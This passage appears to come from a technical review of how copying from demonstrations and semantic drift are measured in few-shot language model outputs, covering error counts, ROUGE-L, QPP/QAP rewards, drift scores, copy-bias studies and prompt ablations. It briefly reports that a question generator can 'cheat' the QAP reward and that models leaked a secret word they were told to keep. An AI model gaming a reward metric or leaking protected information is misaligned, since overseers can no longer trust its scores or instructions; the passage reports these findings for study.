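Unlike the four pairs, a 2021 study by Mishra and colleagues includes error counts. They randomly drew 30 instances from each of three tasks and sorted the errors of two models, GPT-3, which was given the task only through the prompt, and BART, which had been trained on other tasks. The percentages below are for the task with the pollen fact and a task that asks for a wrong answer to a question about duration, where a correct answer counts as an error. An output can have several errors at once.

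| Error | GPT-3 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| *Question from a science fact* | | |
| Redundant content | 87% | 0% |
| Vague or invalid question | 30% | 45% |
| Complex or difficult question | 23% | 20% |
| No question at all | 17% | 5% |
| Yes/no question, against the instructions | 10% | 0% |
| *Wrong answer about duration* | | |
| Redundant content | 100% | 0% |
| Not in the intended format | 40% | 5% |
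| Correct answer | 23% | 15% |
| Answer copied from the examples | 20% | 0% |
| Invalid answer | 20% | 30% |

GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large as Chen and colleagues' larger model, copied an answer from the examples in six of 30 cases, so "Oliver" was not just a result of using a small model. The sample is small, though, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 37%.

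BART copied none, which fits the idea that training on tasks reduces copying. But GPT-3 is about 1,200 times BART's size, and BART has a different architecture, in which a separate part of the network reads the input. Either difference could affect copying.

BART did better than GPT-3 mainly on form. It wrote nothing redundant and usually kept to the format, but it wrote more vague or invalid questions. The trained model's pollen question also has good form but bad content. GPT-3's worst category, redundant content, may be weak evidence about its understanding. Mishra and colleagues let it write up to 16 tokens and stopped it early only at two line breaks, so it often had room to continue after a one-word answer. A different stopping rule would probably have removed much of the redundant content.

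Some of the percentages also can't come from 30 outputs, since 45% would be 13.5 outputs, 15% would be 4.5 and 5% would be 1.5. BART's percentages for these two tasks would fit a sample of 20. If that was the sample size, finding no copying is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that copied 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing none.

Scores in the 2022 version are consistent with the copying count. Negative examples put wrong outputs in the prompt, so a model that imitates its prompt should do worse with them. GPT-3's ROUGE-L score fell from 44 without negative examples to 24 with them, while BART's fell from 35 to 32. Mishra and colleagues suggest that BART's training partly made up for the difficulty.

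Efrat and Levy's Turking Test (2020) gave language models the crowdworkers' instructions for three existing datasets. Mishra and colleagues report that Efrat and Levy found no benefit from the instructions, even after gradually simplifying them. Mishra and colleagues did find a benefit, and they attribute the difference to having split the instructions into small tasks with a uniform layout. But for GPT-3 most of the benefit came from the examples, which also gave it plenty of opportunity to copy. Its average ROUGE-L score was 0.14 with the one-sentence prompt alone, 0.16 with the definition added and 0.24 with only positive examples.

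Any such count depends on its list of error types. The list for the science-fact task includes neither drift nor copying from a demonstration, so a rater would have to classify both pollen questions as "vague or invalid". In the 2022 version, Mishra and colleagues sorted 30 erroneous BART outputs for this task into five types. The largest was nonsensical or vague questions, at 47%. The five percentages add up to 65, which they explain by saying that an output can belong to more than one type, but overlap would push the total above 100. If the percentages are shares of the erroneous outputs, at least 35% of those outputs fit none of the five types.

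## Counting drift and copying across many outputs

Sorting outputs by hand is slow, and the counts above cover only 20 or 30 outputs per task. A program can score thousands, but someone must first define exactly what it should count. Published figures for copying range from 1% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences in measures and tasks rather than in models.

### What ROUGE-L misses

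Chen and colleagues relied on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Suppose a model has to turn "A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854" into a question, and the reference is "Who built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854?" Here are two invented outputs with their scores.

| Output | Words | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
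| Who built the Harlow mill in 1911? | 7 | who built the … in (4 words) | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Which company put up the lighthouse at Corrie? | 8 | the … lighthouse (2 words) | 4/15 = 0.27 |

The mill has nothing to do with the lighthouse, and if it came from a demonstration, the model copied as well as drifted. The mill question still scores twice as high as the faithful one because it shares the reference's frame, "Who built the … in …", which a model can pick up from the demonstrations alone.

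Spataru and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had the largest Llama 2 model write 5,000 encyclopedia articles and compared them with the real ones. Making the model stop early cut the average article from 223 tokens to 60 and raised ROUGE-L from 4.2 to 6.9, but two scores for overlapping facts fell, from 19.5 to 12.7 and from 10.6 to 6.1. A third factual score, based on whether questions have the same answers in both texts, rose from 30.9 to 36.6, so even the factual measures moved in different directions.

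### Checking questions with other models

Zhang and Bansal, whose systems wrote a question for a given passage and answer, wanted scores that depend less on wording. They used two other trained models as judges. The question-paraphrasing probability, or QPP, is the probability that the generated question q and the reference question q* are paraphrases. It comes from a classifier that they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and which was right on 86% of the development pairs. The question-answering probability, or QAP, is the probability that a question-answering model gives to the intended answer a* when it reads the passage and the generated question:

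$$\mathrm{QPP}(q)=p_{\text{para}}(q,q^*)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{QAP}(q)=p_{\text{QA}}(a^*\mid q,\text{passage})$$

QAP rests on their observation that the given answer usually doesn't answer a drifted question. Take the library passage again, with "Daniel Voss" as the given answer and "Who sold books to the library?" as the reference. The two models might produce probabilities like these (the numbers are invented):

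| Generated question | QPP | QAP |
|---|---|---|
| From whom did the library buy books? | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Who bought most of the books? | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Who was a retired teacher? | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Which retired teacher, Daniel Voss? | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| *Average* | *0.24* | *0.71* |

The question about who bought the books scores low on both measures because its answer is Ruth Amsel. "Who was a retired teacher?" is a good question for the answer "Daniel Voss", but its QPP is low because it asks about a different fact. The last question is useless because it contains its own answer, yet its scores are almost the same. Zhang and Bansal warn that a question writer can "cheat" QAP by copying words in or near the answer.

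Another weakness of QAP is that a low score can reflect a problem with the answering model rather than drift in the question. In one of their own examples, the passage says that a university first offered a master of arts in the 1854–1855 academic year, and the given answer is "1854". "When did the university begin offering a master of arts?" is a good question for that answer, but its QAP is only 18%. The answering model may have divided its probability between "1854" and longer phrases such as "1854–1855".

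Zhang and Bansal also used the two probabilities as training rewards. For each passage, their system sampled one question at random and wrote another by always taking the most probable word. If the sampled question had a QAP of 0.6 and the other 0.4, training made the sampled question more probable, in proportion to the difference of 0.2. If the sampled question had the lower score, training made it less probable. Rewards alone led to poorly readable questions, so they mixed this reward loss with the ordinary next-word loss:

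$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}}$$

They set γ to 0.99 for QPP and 0.97 for QAP, so the ordinary loss had three times as much weight with QAP as with QPP. The extra weight was meant to discourage cheating. To use both rewards, they alternated between them. The averages below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | QPP | QAP |
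|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.89 | 27.29 | 45.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.51 | 27.06 | 46.31 |
| QPP | 46.45 | 28.13 | 47.63 |
| QAP | 46.45 | 27.49 | 48.76 |
| QPP and QAP | 46.68 | 28.03 | 48.37 |

Training on a score will usually raise that score, so the effect of each reward on the other measures is more informative. Rewarding QPP raised QAP by 2.5 points, which suggests a real improvement. Rewarding QAP barely changed QPP. Rewarding ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L but slightly lowered QPP, so the extra word overlap did not bring the questions closer to the references in meaning.

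Raters only slightly favored the system with both rewards, choosing it in 160 of 300 blind comparisons. They chose the system without rewards in 131 and called 9 a tie. If they had no real preference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in ten.

The best evidence that QAP detects bad questions is that filtering with it improves training data. Zhang and Bansal generated about 120,000 questions for new Wikipedia passages and trained a question-answering model on them. The model's answers exactly matched 54.6% of those in a human-written development set. Removing the questions with a QAP below 0.2, about 30% of the total, raised this to 61.2% despite the smaller training set. That 30% is a rough estimate of how often the questions and answers did not match, but it probably includes some good questions, since the one about the master of arts would also fall below the threshold.

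Either score would need careful interpretation with few-shot outputs. Chen and colleagues' question-writing tasks have reference questions, so one could compute QPP for them, but both pollen questions would probably score near zero, which would hide the fact that one of them kept more of the source fact. QAP could even be too high for the Harlow mill question, because an answering model that has to pick a phrase from the lighthouse sentence may well pick "a shipping company", the only builder there.

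### Finding where a long text goes wrong

Spataru and colleagues measured how consistently true facts come before false ones in longer texts. A language model split each biography into single facts, and an automatic check against Wikipedia labelled each one supported or unsupported. True but irrelevant facts also counted as unsupported, such as a mention in a biography of Iggy Azalea that Mariah Carey is a singer.

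Let a text have N facts, with sᵢ = 1 if fact i is supported and 0 if it isn't. For a split after fact k, take the share of supported facts before the split and the share of unsupported facts after it, and average the two. The semantic drift score is the highest such average over all permitted splits:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\max_{m\le k\le N-m}\ \frac12\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right)$$

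The factor of one half keeps the score between 0 and 1. The parameter m is the minimum number of facts on each side of the split. The best split is called the "drift point".

Suppose a biography has ten facts, of which numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 are true, and m is 3.

| Split after fact | True before | False after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 4/7 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 4/6 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
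| 6 | 4/6 | 3/4 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0.62 |

The score is 0.80, and the drift point comes after the fifth fact. But with m = 1, splits after the second and eighth facts would both score 0.81, so the drift point could be near either end of the text.

The 500 biographies by the largest Llama 2 model had an average semantic drift score of 0.78, or 0.80 without those that were entirely right or entirely wrong. The other models tested, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Spataru and colleagues describe 0.8 as very high and expect about 0.5 for a text with no clear separation between correct and incorrect facts.

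That expectation looks too low, because the score is the highest value across many splits. The average Llama 2 biography had about 44 facts, of which about 20 were true. If the first fact is true, then for a split right after it, 100% of the facts before the split are true and 24 of the 43 facts after it (56%) are false, which averages to 0.78. With m = 1, that biography would score at least 0.78 whatever the order of the other facts. Spataru and colleagues report that changing m affected the scores only slightly, but the average score alone is weak evidence of drift.

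Their shuffling test is better evidence. For the roughly 40% of biographies that scored 0.75 or more, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and counted how often the score was at least as high. The main text gives an average probability below 0.02, while the appendix gives less than 0.02% of shuffles, a hundred times smaller. On either figure, chance is unlikely to explain most of these scores. The finding that models start with true facts and then go wrong is well supported for about two in five biographies, but not for most.

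If false facts come late, stopping early should remove more of them than of the true ones. The table gives approximate averages per biography for several stopping rules.

| When the model stops | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 19.6 | 24.3 | 45% |
| At the drift point | 8.2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| When the end-of-text token is among the five most probable | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58% |
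| When sentences agree much less with three other samples | 9.1 | 4.3 | 68% |

Stopping at the drift point requires already knowing which facts are true, so that row is a best case. The other two rules don't need that knowledge, but both lose more than half of the true facts. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the use. Spataru and colleagues suggest medical advice as a case where saying less is better than saying something false.

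The score measures only the order of the errors. Falcon-7B got 25% of its facts right and scored 0.77, while GPT-4 got 54% right and scored 0.78. A biography in which every fact is false scores 0.5, lower than one that begins with correct facts and then becomes false. The formula also gives zero to any text with fewer than 2m facts, so a short few-shot answer would count as free of drift even if the model had made it up.

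### Copied answers as a share of errors

Copying is easier to define than drift. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, count an output as copied if it is wrong and matches one of the demonstrated outputs. Their main example is counting vowels. If the prompt shows "Dolphin → 2" and "Beautiful → 5" and the query is "Octopus", 3 is correct, 2 and 5 are copying errors, and 4 is some other error. They defined copying this way partly to find "copying neurons", which they then switched off.

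In the published version, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) report the share of vowel-counting errors that were copies. The last row of the table below shows how often a wrong number would match a demonstration by chance. This rate is calculated by assuming that the possible answers run from 1 to 8, that the demonstrated answers all differ, and that the correct answer is never among them, as in the two-demonstration prompts that Ali and colleagues built. With two demonstrations, two of the seven possible wrong numbers are in the prompt.

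| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 94% | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Bloom-560M | 75% | 39% | 58% | 69% |
| OPT-1.3B | 95% | 38% | 68% | 80% |
| *Random wrong number* | *14%* | *29%* | *43%* | *57%* |

With one demonstration, the models clearly copied, which is perhaps understandable, since "Dolphin → 2" alone hardly shows that the task is to count vowels. With two demonstrations, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were only about ten points above chance. With four, Bloom-560M was still only 12 points above, while OPT-1.3B was 23. Real guesses would match the demonstrated answers even more often than random ones, because most words have two to four vowels, so both the guesses and the demonstrations would cluster in that range. But an output that isn't a number can't match. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also make such errors by misreading the pattern.

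Comparing each wrong output with the demonstrations from another prompt would give a better baseline. If 80% of a model's errors matched the demonstrations in their own prompt and 50% matched those in another prompt, the 30-point difference would be a fairer measure of copying than the 80%.

Luck matters much less in the other tasks that Ali and colleagues examined in 2024, such as forming plurals. A model that turns "cat" into "dogs" just after seeing "dog → dogs" has almost certainly copied. For the same three models, they report that most errors on these tasks were copies, though they show the shares only in a bar chart. This is stronger evidence than the vowel counts, and it makes "Oliver" look like an ordinary error for a model of that size. (OPT-1.3B is about as large as the model that wrote it.)

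Copying can make up a larger share of errors even as it becomes less frequent. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 200 outputs, and 60 of them are copies. After some training, it makes 30 errors in 200 outputs, and 24 of them are copies. Copies have risen from 60% to 80% of errors but fallen from 30% to 12% of outputs. A study of intermediate training that reported only the share of errors would make copying appear to have increased.

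### Lower rates in other models

*Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (Katz, Geva and Berant, 2022) reports much less copying in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Katz and colleagues asked the model which facts someone would need to look up to answer a question. For "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of *Origin of Species*?", these would include the year Linnaeus died and the year the book came out. They gave the model 16 demonstrations in the prompt and counted how often it copied a kind of fact from one of them.

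With randomly chosen demonstrations, the model copied from the demonstrations in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the dataset. The rate fell to 1% or 2% with demonstrations that needed different kinds of facts from the new question, and rose to between 21% and 33% with similar ones. The model's answers were also better with similar demonstrations, so many of the copies may have been correct. For example, if a demonstration and the new question both call for a year of death, the model should write "year of death" again. Within each dataset, copying had almost no correlation with answer quality.

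The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that large models copy less. Katz and colleagues counted copies among all outputs, right or wrong, and used a different task. They also note that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 differently from the original GPT-3, so its size may not be why it copied less. The task alone can make a large difference. Ali and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B copied in 79% of its errors on vowel counting with four demonstrations, but in only 24% on a task of counting objects.

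Newer results are also evidence against size as the main explanation. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) classifies the outputs of models from several families as correct, copied or something else. Among the Pythia models, the share of copied outputs rose with size, from 13% at 410 million parameters to 47% at 12 billion. Qwen2.5 3B, a quarter the size of the largest Pythia model, copied on 2% of prompts and was correct on 57%. Counted as a share of all errors, as Ali and colleagues do, copying accounts for 48% for Pythia 12B and 5% for Qwen2.5 3B. The two families differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison doesn't show what reduced the copying, but the reduction evidently didn't require a larger model.

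### When a match is not a copy

Different measures can give different results for the same outputs. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong. Three of the wrong answers match a demonstration, and two of those match the latest one. One right answer also matches the latest demonstration.

| What counts as copied | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and matches any demonstration, as a share of errors | 3/5 | 60% |
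| Matches any demonstration, as a share of all outputs | 4/10 | 40% |
| Matches the latest demonstration, as a share of all outputs | 3/10 | 30% |

The last row is the copy rate from *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*. It doesn't count copies from earlier demonstrations, which can make up most of a long prompt.

The definition by Ali and colleagues does not work for tasks with few labels. If the only labels are "True" and "False" and the demonstrations include both, every wrong label counts as a copy. The definition also covers only demonstrated outputs. If Oliver appeared in a demonstration's passage but was not its answer, the model's "Oliver" would not count as a copy. A question that reuses most of a demonstrated question and changes one phrase, as the trained model's pollen question may have done, would not count either.

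Copied answers that happen to be right are harder to count. A model that always repeats the latest label will be right about half the time on a balanced true-or-false task, and none of those right answers will count as copying errors. Counting every answer that matches a demonstration's would instead include answers that the model worked out from the input. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by building prompts in which the correct answer never appears among the demonstrations, but ordinary test sets don't guarantee this. The output alone doesn't show whether a right answer was copied, so one has to change the demonstration and see whether the answer changes with it.

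## Experiments that change the prompt

If an answer depends on some part of the prompt, changing that part should change the answer. Researchers have replaced the outputs of demonstrations, scrambled their passages and repeated them word for word, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Most of these experiments show how a model uses its demonstrations. Only a few change the task input, which is necessary to test whether the model ignores it.

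### Random and jumbled outputs

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the same task. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, all with a fixed choice of answers. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

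In a task with two labels, however, about half of the random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. In classification, this lowered the performance of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes did more harm. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label directly. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Demonstrations containing only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. The models seem to learn from demonstrations mainly what the answers look like, what kind of text to expect as input and how inputs and answers alternate. A model that learns this way could answer the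 library question with "Agnes Pell".

MetaICL, the model that had trained on labelled tasks laid out as few-shot prompts, lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that such training encourages a model to rely on simple features like the format and to ignore which label goes with which input. Chen and colleagues' training sequences have the same layout, so the same could happen there. The changing labels in their classification task might counteract it. (Random labels during training are a different experiment, since they change the weights.)

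There are also exceptions to the averages. On a dataset of financial sentences, GPT-J lost almost 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) revisited the experiment with different shares of wrong labels and found that reversed labels substantially lower classification scores, which Min and colleagues acknowledge. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that when demonstrations were chosen to resemble the task input, random labels significantly lowered scores on almost every dataset.

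None of these tasks required the model to compose an answer. Min and colleagues guessed that correct outputs might also be unnecessary in tasks that do, but left the question open. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes, 2023) tested translation with several OpenAI models. Jumbling the words of the source sentences in the demonstrations made little difference to translation quality, but jumbling the words of their translations lowered it a lot. For one model translating English into German, an automatic quality score was 34.21 with intact demonstrations, 35.20 with jumbled sources and 25.45 with jumbled translations. The model may simply have copied the form of the jumbled translations.

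Pairing each source sentence with the translation of a different sentence also lowered quality, and the loss grew with the number of demonstrations. So in translation the pairing matters, even though the word order of the source sentences doesn't.

### Demonstrations that resemble the task input

A model can also copy the label of a particular demonstration, which Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) call the "copying effect" in *Z-ICL*. They had models label customer reviews "great" or "terrible" and included the test review among the demonstrations. GPT-J copied the demonstration's label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

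The result with wrong labels is more informative. With ordinary, correctly labelled demonstrations, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have agreed with a wrong label about 16% of the time. With the identical demonstration, it agreed with the wrong label 74% of the time.

The model has to use the task input to find the demonstration that matches it, so this is not ignored input. Following the wrong label may not be a mistake either, since a person who had just seen the same review labelled "great" might conclude that the task has an unusual rule. The effect is more clearly harmful when the demonstration is only similar to the task input, not identical. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a demonstration and the task input both say that a player isn't worth the price, and the model gives the input whichever label the demonstration has.

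Their scoring method makes these percentages harder to interpret. They used "channel" scoring, which picks the label that makes the review most probable, rather than the label that is most probable after the review. If the same review already appears next to "terrible" in the prompt, a model that tends to repeat text will give the review an especially high probability after "terrible". Some of the effect may therefore come from repeating the review rather than copying the label.

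Lyu and colleagues make demonstrations from raw text by finding sentences similar to the task input and giving them random labels, so copied labels would often be wrong. They reduced this copying by using the sentence next to each similar one in the source text, instead of the similar sentence itself, and by replacing the labels in the demonstrations with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". On six datasets, GPT-J's average score rose from 58.5 to 65.8, compared with 67.9 when the demonstrations were correctly labelled. On three others, from domains that the raw text did not cover, it rose from 56.3 to 67.7, compared with 72.6 with correct labels.

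### Repetition

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four demonstrations and asked it to complete facts such as "Obama was born in". In 50.2% of cases it repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, although the correct answer was among them in only 24.7%. At least a quarter of all its answers were therefore copying errors. In their main results the model was right about 36% of the time on this task, so copies made up at least two in five of its errors. The model overused the answers of the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, and those of the last two by 14 and 16. (These add up to more than the total excess, probably because several demonstrations can have the same answer.)

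Repetition makes copying even more likely. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt and measured the probability that Meta's LLaMA-7B assigned to "A" after "Answer is". It rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The effect doesn't require whole sentences to match. When the researchers kept two adjacent tokens and replaced the rest with random ones each time, several repetitions raised the probability of the second token from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens stood between the two, it rose to about 0.2. The effect was stronger in larger models.

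The same tendency helps a model keep to a format. When Yan and colleagues masked the text of the demonstrated questions and options in multiple-choice prompts, LLaMA-65B remained just as likely to answer with one of the letters A to D. It became much less likely to do so when they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" in the demonstrations. They trace the tendency to pretraining text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to occur again, so a model that learns to predict such text well will also learn to predict repetition.

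*Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (Pu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested longer outputs by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie write a character's next line in a Chinese conversation. In one condition, every demonstration contained the same conversation as the task input, each time with a different reply written by a human expert. An automatic rater scored the models' lines from 0 to 1.

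| Five demonstrations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random other conversations | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.487 |
| The same conversation, different replies | 0.094 | 0.193 | 0.340 |

The experts had written only five replies per conversation, so any prompt with more than five demonstrations had to repeat some. As Pu and colleagues added demonstrations, the models' replies became closer to the experts' until they were verbatim copies, which the researchers confirmed by reading them. With only five demonstrations, an instruction to refer to the examples or imitate their wording raised GPT-3.5's ratings significantly, but the model was again mostly copying the experts' replies.

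These copies are not copying errors in the sense used here, because an expert's reply to the same conversation is a suitable answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of an exact match with the task input, since both were present. It does show that verbatim copying of whole replies is not limited to small pretrained models.

### Nonsense in place of the demonstration passages

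In *Lost in the Passage*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested passages and written answers like those in the library prompt. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages that contain the answers. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, and a version of Llama2-13B adapted to long prompts. In each demonstration, they replaced the passage with either shuffled tokens drawn from it or tokens generated entirely at random, including fragments of other languages.

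The scores below are for four demonstrations. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, up to a maximum of 100.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 74.4 |
| Complete | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Passages removed | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Shuffled passage tokens, a quarter of the length | 70.2 | 86.9 |
| Random tokens, a quarter of the length | 74.5 | 89.0 |
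| Random tokens in place of the questions | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| Random tokens in place of the answers | 64.2 | 7.3 |

Random passages did no harm with either model, but it is less certain that they helped. All the exact-match scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test questions. If so, Mistral produced 15 more exact matches with random passages than with real ones, and Llama produced 8 more, but a difference of 8 could easily be luck. Both models scored higher with each of the eight kinds of nonsense that Sun and colleagues tried than with complete passages, but these comparisons all share the same questions and baseline, so they are not independent.

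With the passages removed from the demonstrations altogether, Mistral did almost as well as with random tokens, but Llama lost 14 points and scored lower than it did with no demonstrations. The task input always had a passage, so demonstrations without one no longer matched its layout. Llama may have needed some kind of text in that position to recognise the pattern.

Llama's score of 7.3 with random answers is the most striking result. It answered well with no demonstrations, so the bad ones must have overridden an ability it already had. It probably imitated them and wrote nonsense. Mistral, which was trained on instructions, lost only about four points. But random tokens are not plausible answers. Giving each demonstration a real answer from another question would show whether the models need correct answers or only plausible ones.

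Sun and colleagues conclude that language models cannot learn how a demonstration's passage relates to its answer. Their results support a weaker claim, that the models didn't need to learn this for the task. The prompt already included instructions, before and after the demonstrations, to answer the question from the given passage.

The results are also less uniform on their other task, writing wrong options for multiple-choice reading tests. The metric is BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with reference answers. With four demonstrations, Mistral scored 6.10 with the real passages and between 4.81 and 5.46 with the four kinds of nonsense. A chat version of Llama2-13B fell from 6.01 to between 5.29 and 5.47, while the long-prompt version improved. Sun and colleagues regard these scores as comparable, but Mistral's fell by 10% to 21%. A good wrong option usually takes its material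 from the passage, so real passages may teach a model more in this task.

Sun and colleagues changed only the demonstrations and left the test passage intact in every condition, so their results don't show that the models ignored the test passage. The equivalent in the library prompt would be to scramble the ferry and mill demonstrations and leave the library passage intact. A model could ignore both demonstrations and still use the library passage. High scores don't prove that it used the passage either, because a model may know the answer to a trivia question from pretraining.

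### Swapping or blanking the task input

Experimenters can test directly for ignored input by swapping the task input while keeping the demonstrations fixed, as in the earlier example of the library and the bridge. They can also blank the input, for instance by writing "N/A" in place of the passage.

Comparing probabilities is better than comparing final outputs, because a model's bias towards one label can hide its use of the input. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 two demonstrations of labelling film reviews, one positive and one negative, followed by "N/A" as the review. The model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 50%. When a prompt causes a strong bias of this kind, a model labels many negative reviews positive and can appear to ignore the reviews. But with one such prompt, counting a review as positive only when the model gave "Positive"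 a probability above 68% produced the right label 94% of the time, which shows that the model was using the reviews.

Blank inputs can introduce a bias of their own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to answer yes, apparently because the two texts match. Using a real input instead avoids this bias.

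The most detailed test on written text is by Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They studied versions of BART that had trained on summarising news articles. At each token of a summary, they compared the model's probabilities with and without the article, using the distance

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two probabilities of token i. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. They also ran the original BART, from before the summary training, without the article. On one dataset, both predictions made without the article were within 0.5 of the full model's for 17.6% of tokens. For 69.6%, neither was. The tokens that did not need the article were often words like "of" and "the", or the rest of a familiar name, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq".

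These figures probably overstate how much of a summary the model could write without the article. Every run continued the same partial summary, which the model had written with access to the article. "Khan" is easy to predict after "Sadiq", but the article was presumably needed to predict "Sadiq". Testing a whole answer for ignored input therefore requires generating it again from the beginning. BART was also trained specifically on summaries and was given no demonstrations, so its rates can't be used as estimates for a few-shot model.

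More recent experiments replace the passage that contains the answer. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) tested questions about facts that models had failed to predict in web text. An ordinarily trained model's most probable token was correct in 45.1% of cases with the right passage, 11.7% with a shuffled passage, and 10.8% without any passage, though the last figure comes from a subset of the questions. The model clearly used the passage, but the test covers only one token of each answer and only difficult facts.

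*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contradicts what models have learned, for example by naming the wrong capital for a country, so an answer that follows the prompt must have come from it. All 31 models were more likely to follow the prompt's claim when it was written as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens instead of one sentence, and the probability of the prompt's answer rose by a median of 0.19. How much a model uses its input therefore depends partly on how that input is written, and a swap test with very short inputs could understate how much the model would use longer ones.

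The same method can reveal influences that a search for matching words would miss. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but another model, given the secret and two stories, could pick the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models tended to write the same few jokes whatever the secret was. An output could similarly copy a demonstration's theme without copying any of its words, and a reader would then mistake the copying for drift. To locate such an influence, one could remove the prompt's words one at a time and measure the change in the probability of the whole response, as in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026).

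The most direct test of Chen and colleagues' claim would be to swap the input of a few-shot prompt and compare the complete written answers, but none of these experiments does this. One could do it inexpensively by running 100 task inputs with the same demonstrations, before and after the extra training, and counting how often two unrelated inputs produce the same answer. A fall in that number would be evidence that the training had made the model ignore its input less often.

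### Remedies that need no training

A blank input can also help correct a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues divide the probability of each possible first token by its probability when the input is blank, so that an answer favoured regardless of the input loses its advantage. With four demonstrations, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news into four topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It had much less effect on completing facts, where accuracy went from 35.8% to 37.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and from 62.0% to 61.8% for the largest. The gains were sometimes larger when the answer was a phrase from the input. For example, the smaller model's accuracy at extracting departure dates from flight requests rose from 75.0% to 83.4%. *RBCorr* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline for correcting biased answers.

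*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduces a related method, context-aware decoding, which makes a similar comparison at every token. Let c be the passage, x the question and α a number that sets the strength of the correction. The new probabilities are proportional to

$$p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fraction is large for tokens that the passage makes more probable. To apply this to the library prompt, one would keep the demonstrations in both runs and remove only the library passage from one of them. Suppose "Agnes" has a probability of 0.35 with the passage and 0.40 without it, while "Daniel" has 0.33 and 0.05. With α = 0.5, "Agnes" gets a weight of 0.33 and "Daniel" 0.85, so the correct name now ranks higher. But the method can't prevent misreadings, because the passage also makes "Ruth" more probable.

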